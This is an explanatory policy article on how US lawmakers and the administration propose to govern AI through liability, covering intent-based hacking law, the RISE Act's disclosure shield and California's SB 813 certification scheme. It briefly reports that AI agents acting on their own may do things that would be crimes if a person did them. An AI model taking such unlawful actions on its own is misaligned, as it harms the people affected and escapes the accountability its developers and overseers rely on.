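By October 2026 the Trump administration was promoting liability as an alternative to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Sacks also argued that existing liability law would work better than regulation, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). On October 9 the administration's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents at once and repair the harm but did not specify a penalty.

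Existing law may not support governing AI through liability. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts by itself. Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, and that there might be nobody to hold liable. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, was more confident that judges could adapt old principles to new cases, but still urged Congress to adopt strict liability.

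The administration had taken a different position in March, when its legislative framework opposed holding developers responsible for third parties' misuse of their tools and warned against open-ended liability, according to The Fulcrum. The two positions are compatible if developers are liable for what an agent does on its own but not for what a criminal makes it do. That rule would not cover cases such as a terrorist using a model to build a weapon, which are among the main reasons for regulating frontier models.

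### Shields for disclosure or certification

Other bills would reduce liability in exchange for safety measures. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from lawsuits over mistakes their AI makes when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use it. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about the model's design, abilities and limits. Professionals would remain responsible for the advice they give. NBC News reports that the protection would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

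The idea resembles a rule in drug law that usually lets a company fulfill its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. But the FDA has reviewed a drug's label and the trials behind it, whereas the shield would apply even if nobody had checked the developer's disclosures. A doctor may also be unable to tell when a model's answer is wrong, however much its developer has published. The developer could often fix an error for all users at once, so shielding it from liability would weaken its incentive to take precautions where they would do the most good.

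California's SB 813, a bill from Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney, would have had state-approved private bodies set safety standards and certify models that met them. Early versions gave the developer of a certified model a defense against claims for injury or property damage. The bill stalled in committee in 2025.

Certification could give courts the clear standard they lack, and private bodies might update it faster than a legislature. But developers would choose and pay their certifiers, which creates the same conflict of interest as the paid evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill. A liability shield also makes sense only if the standard is strict, and nobody has yet settled on one for frontier models.
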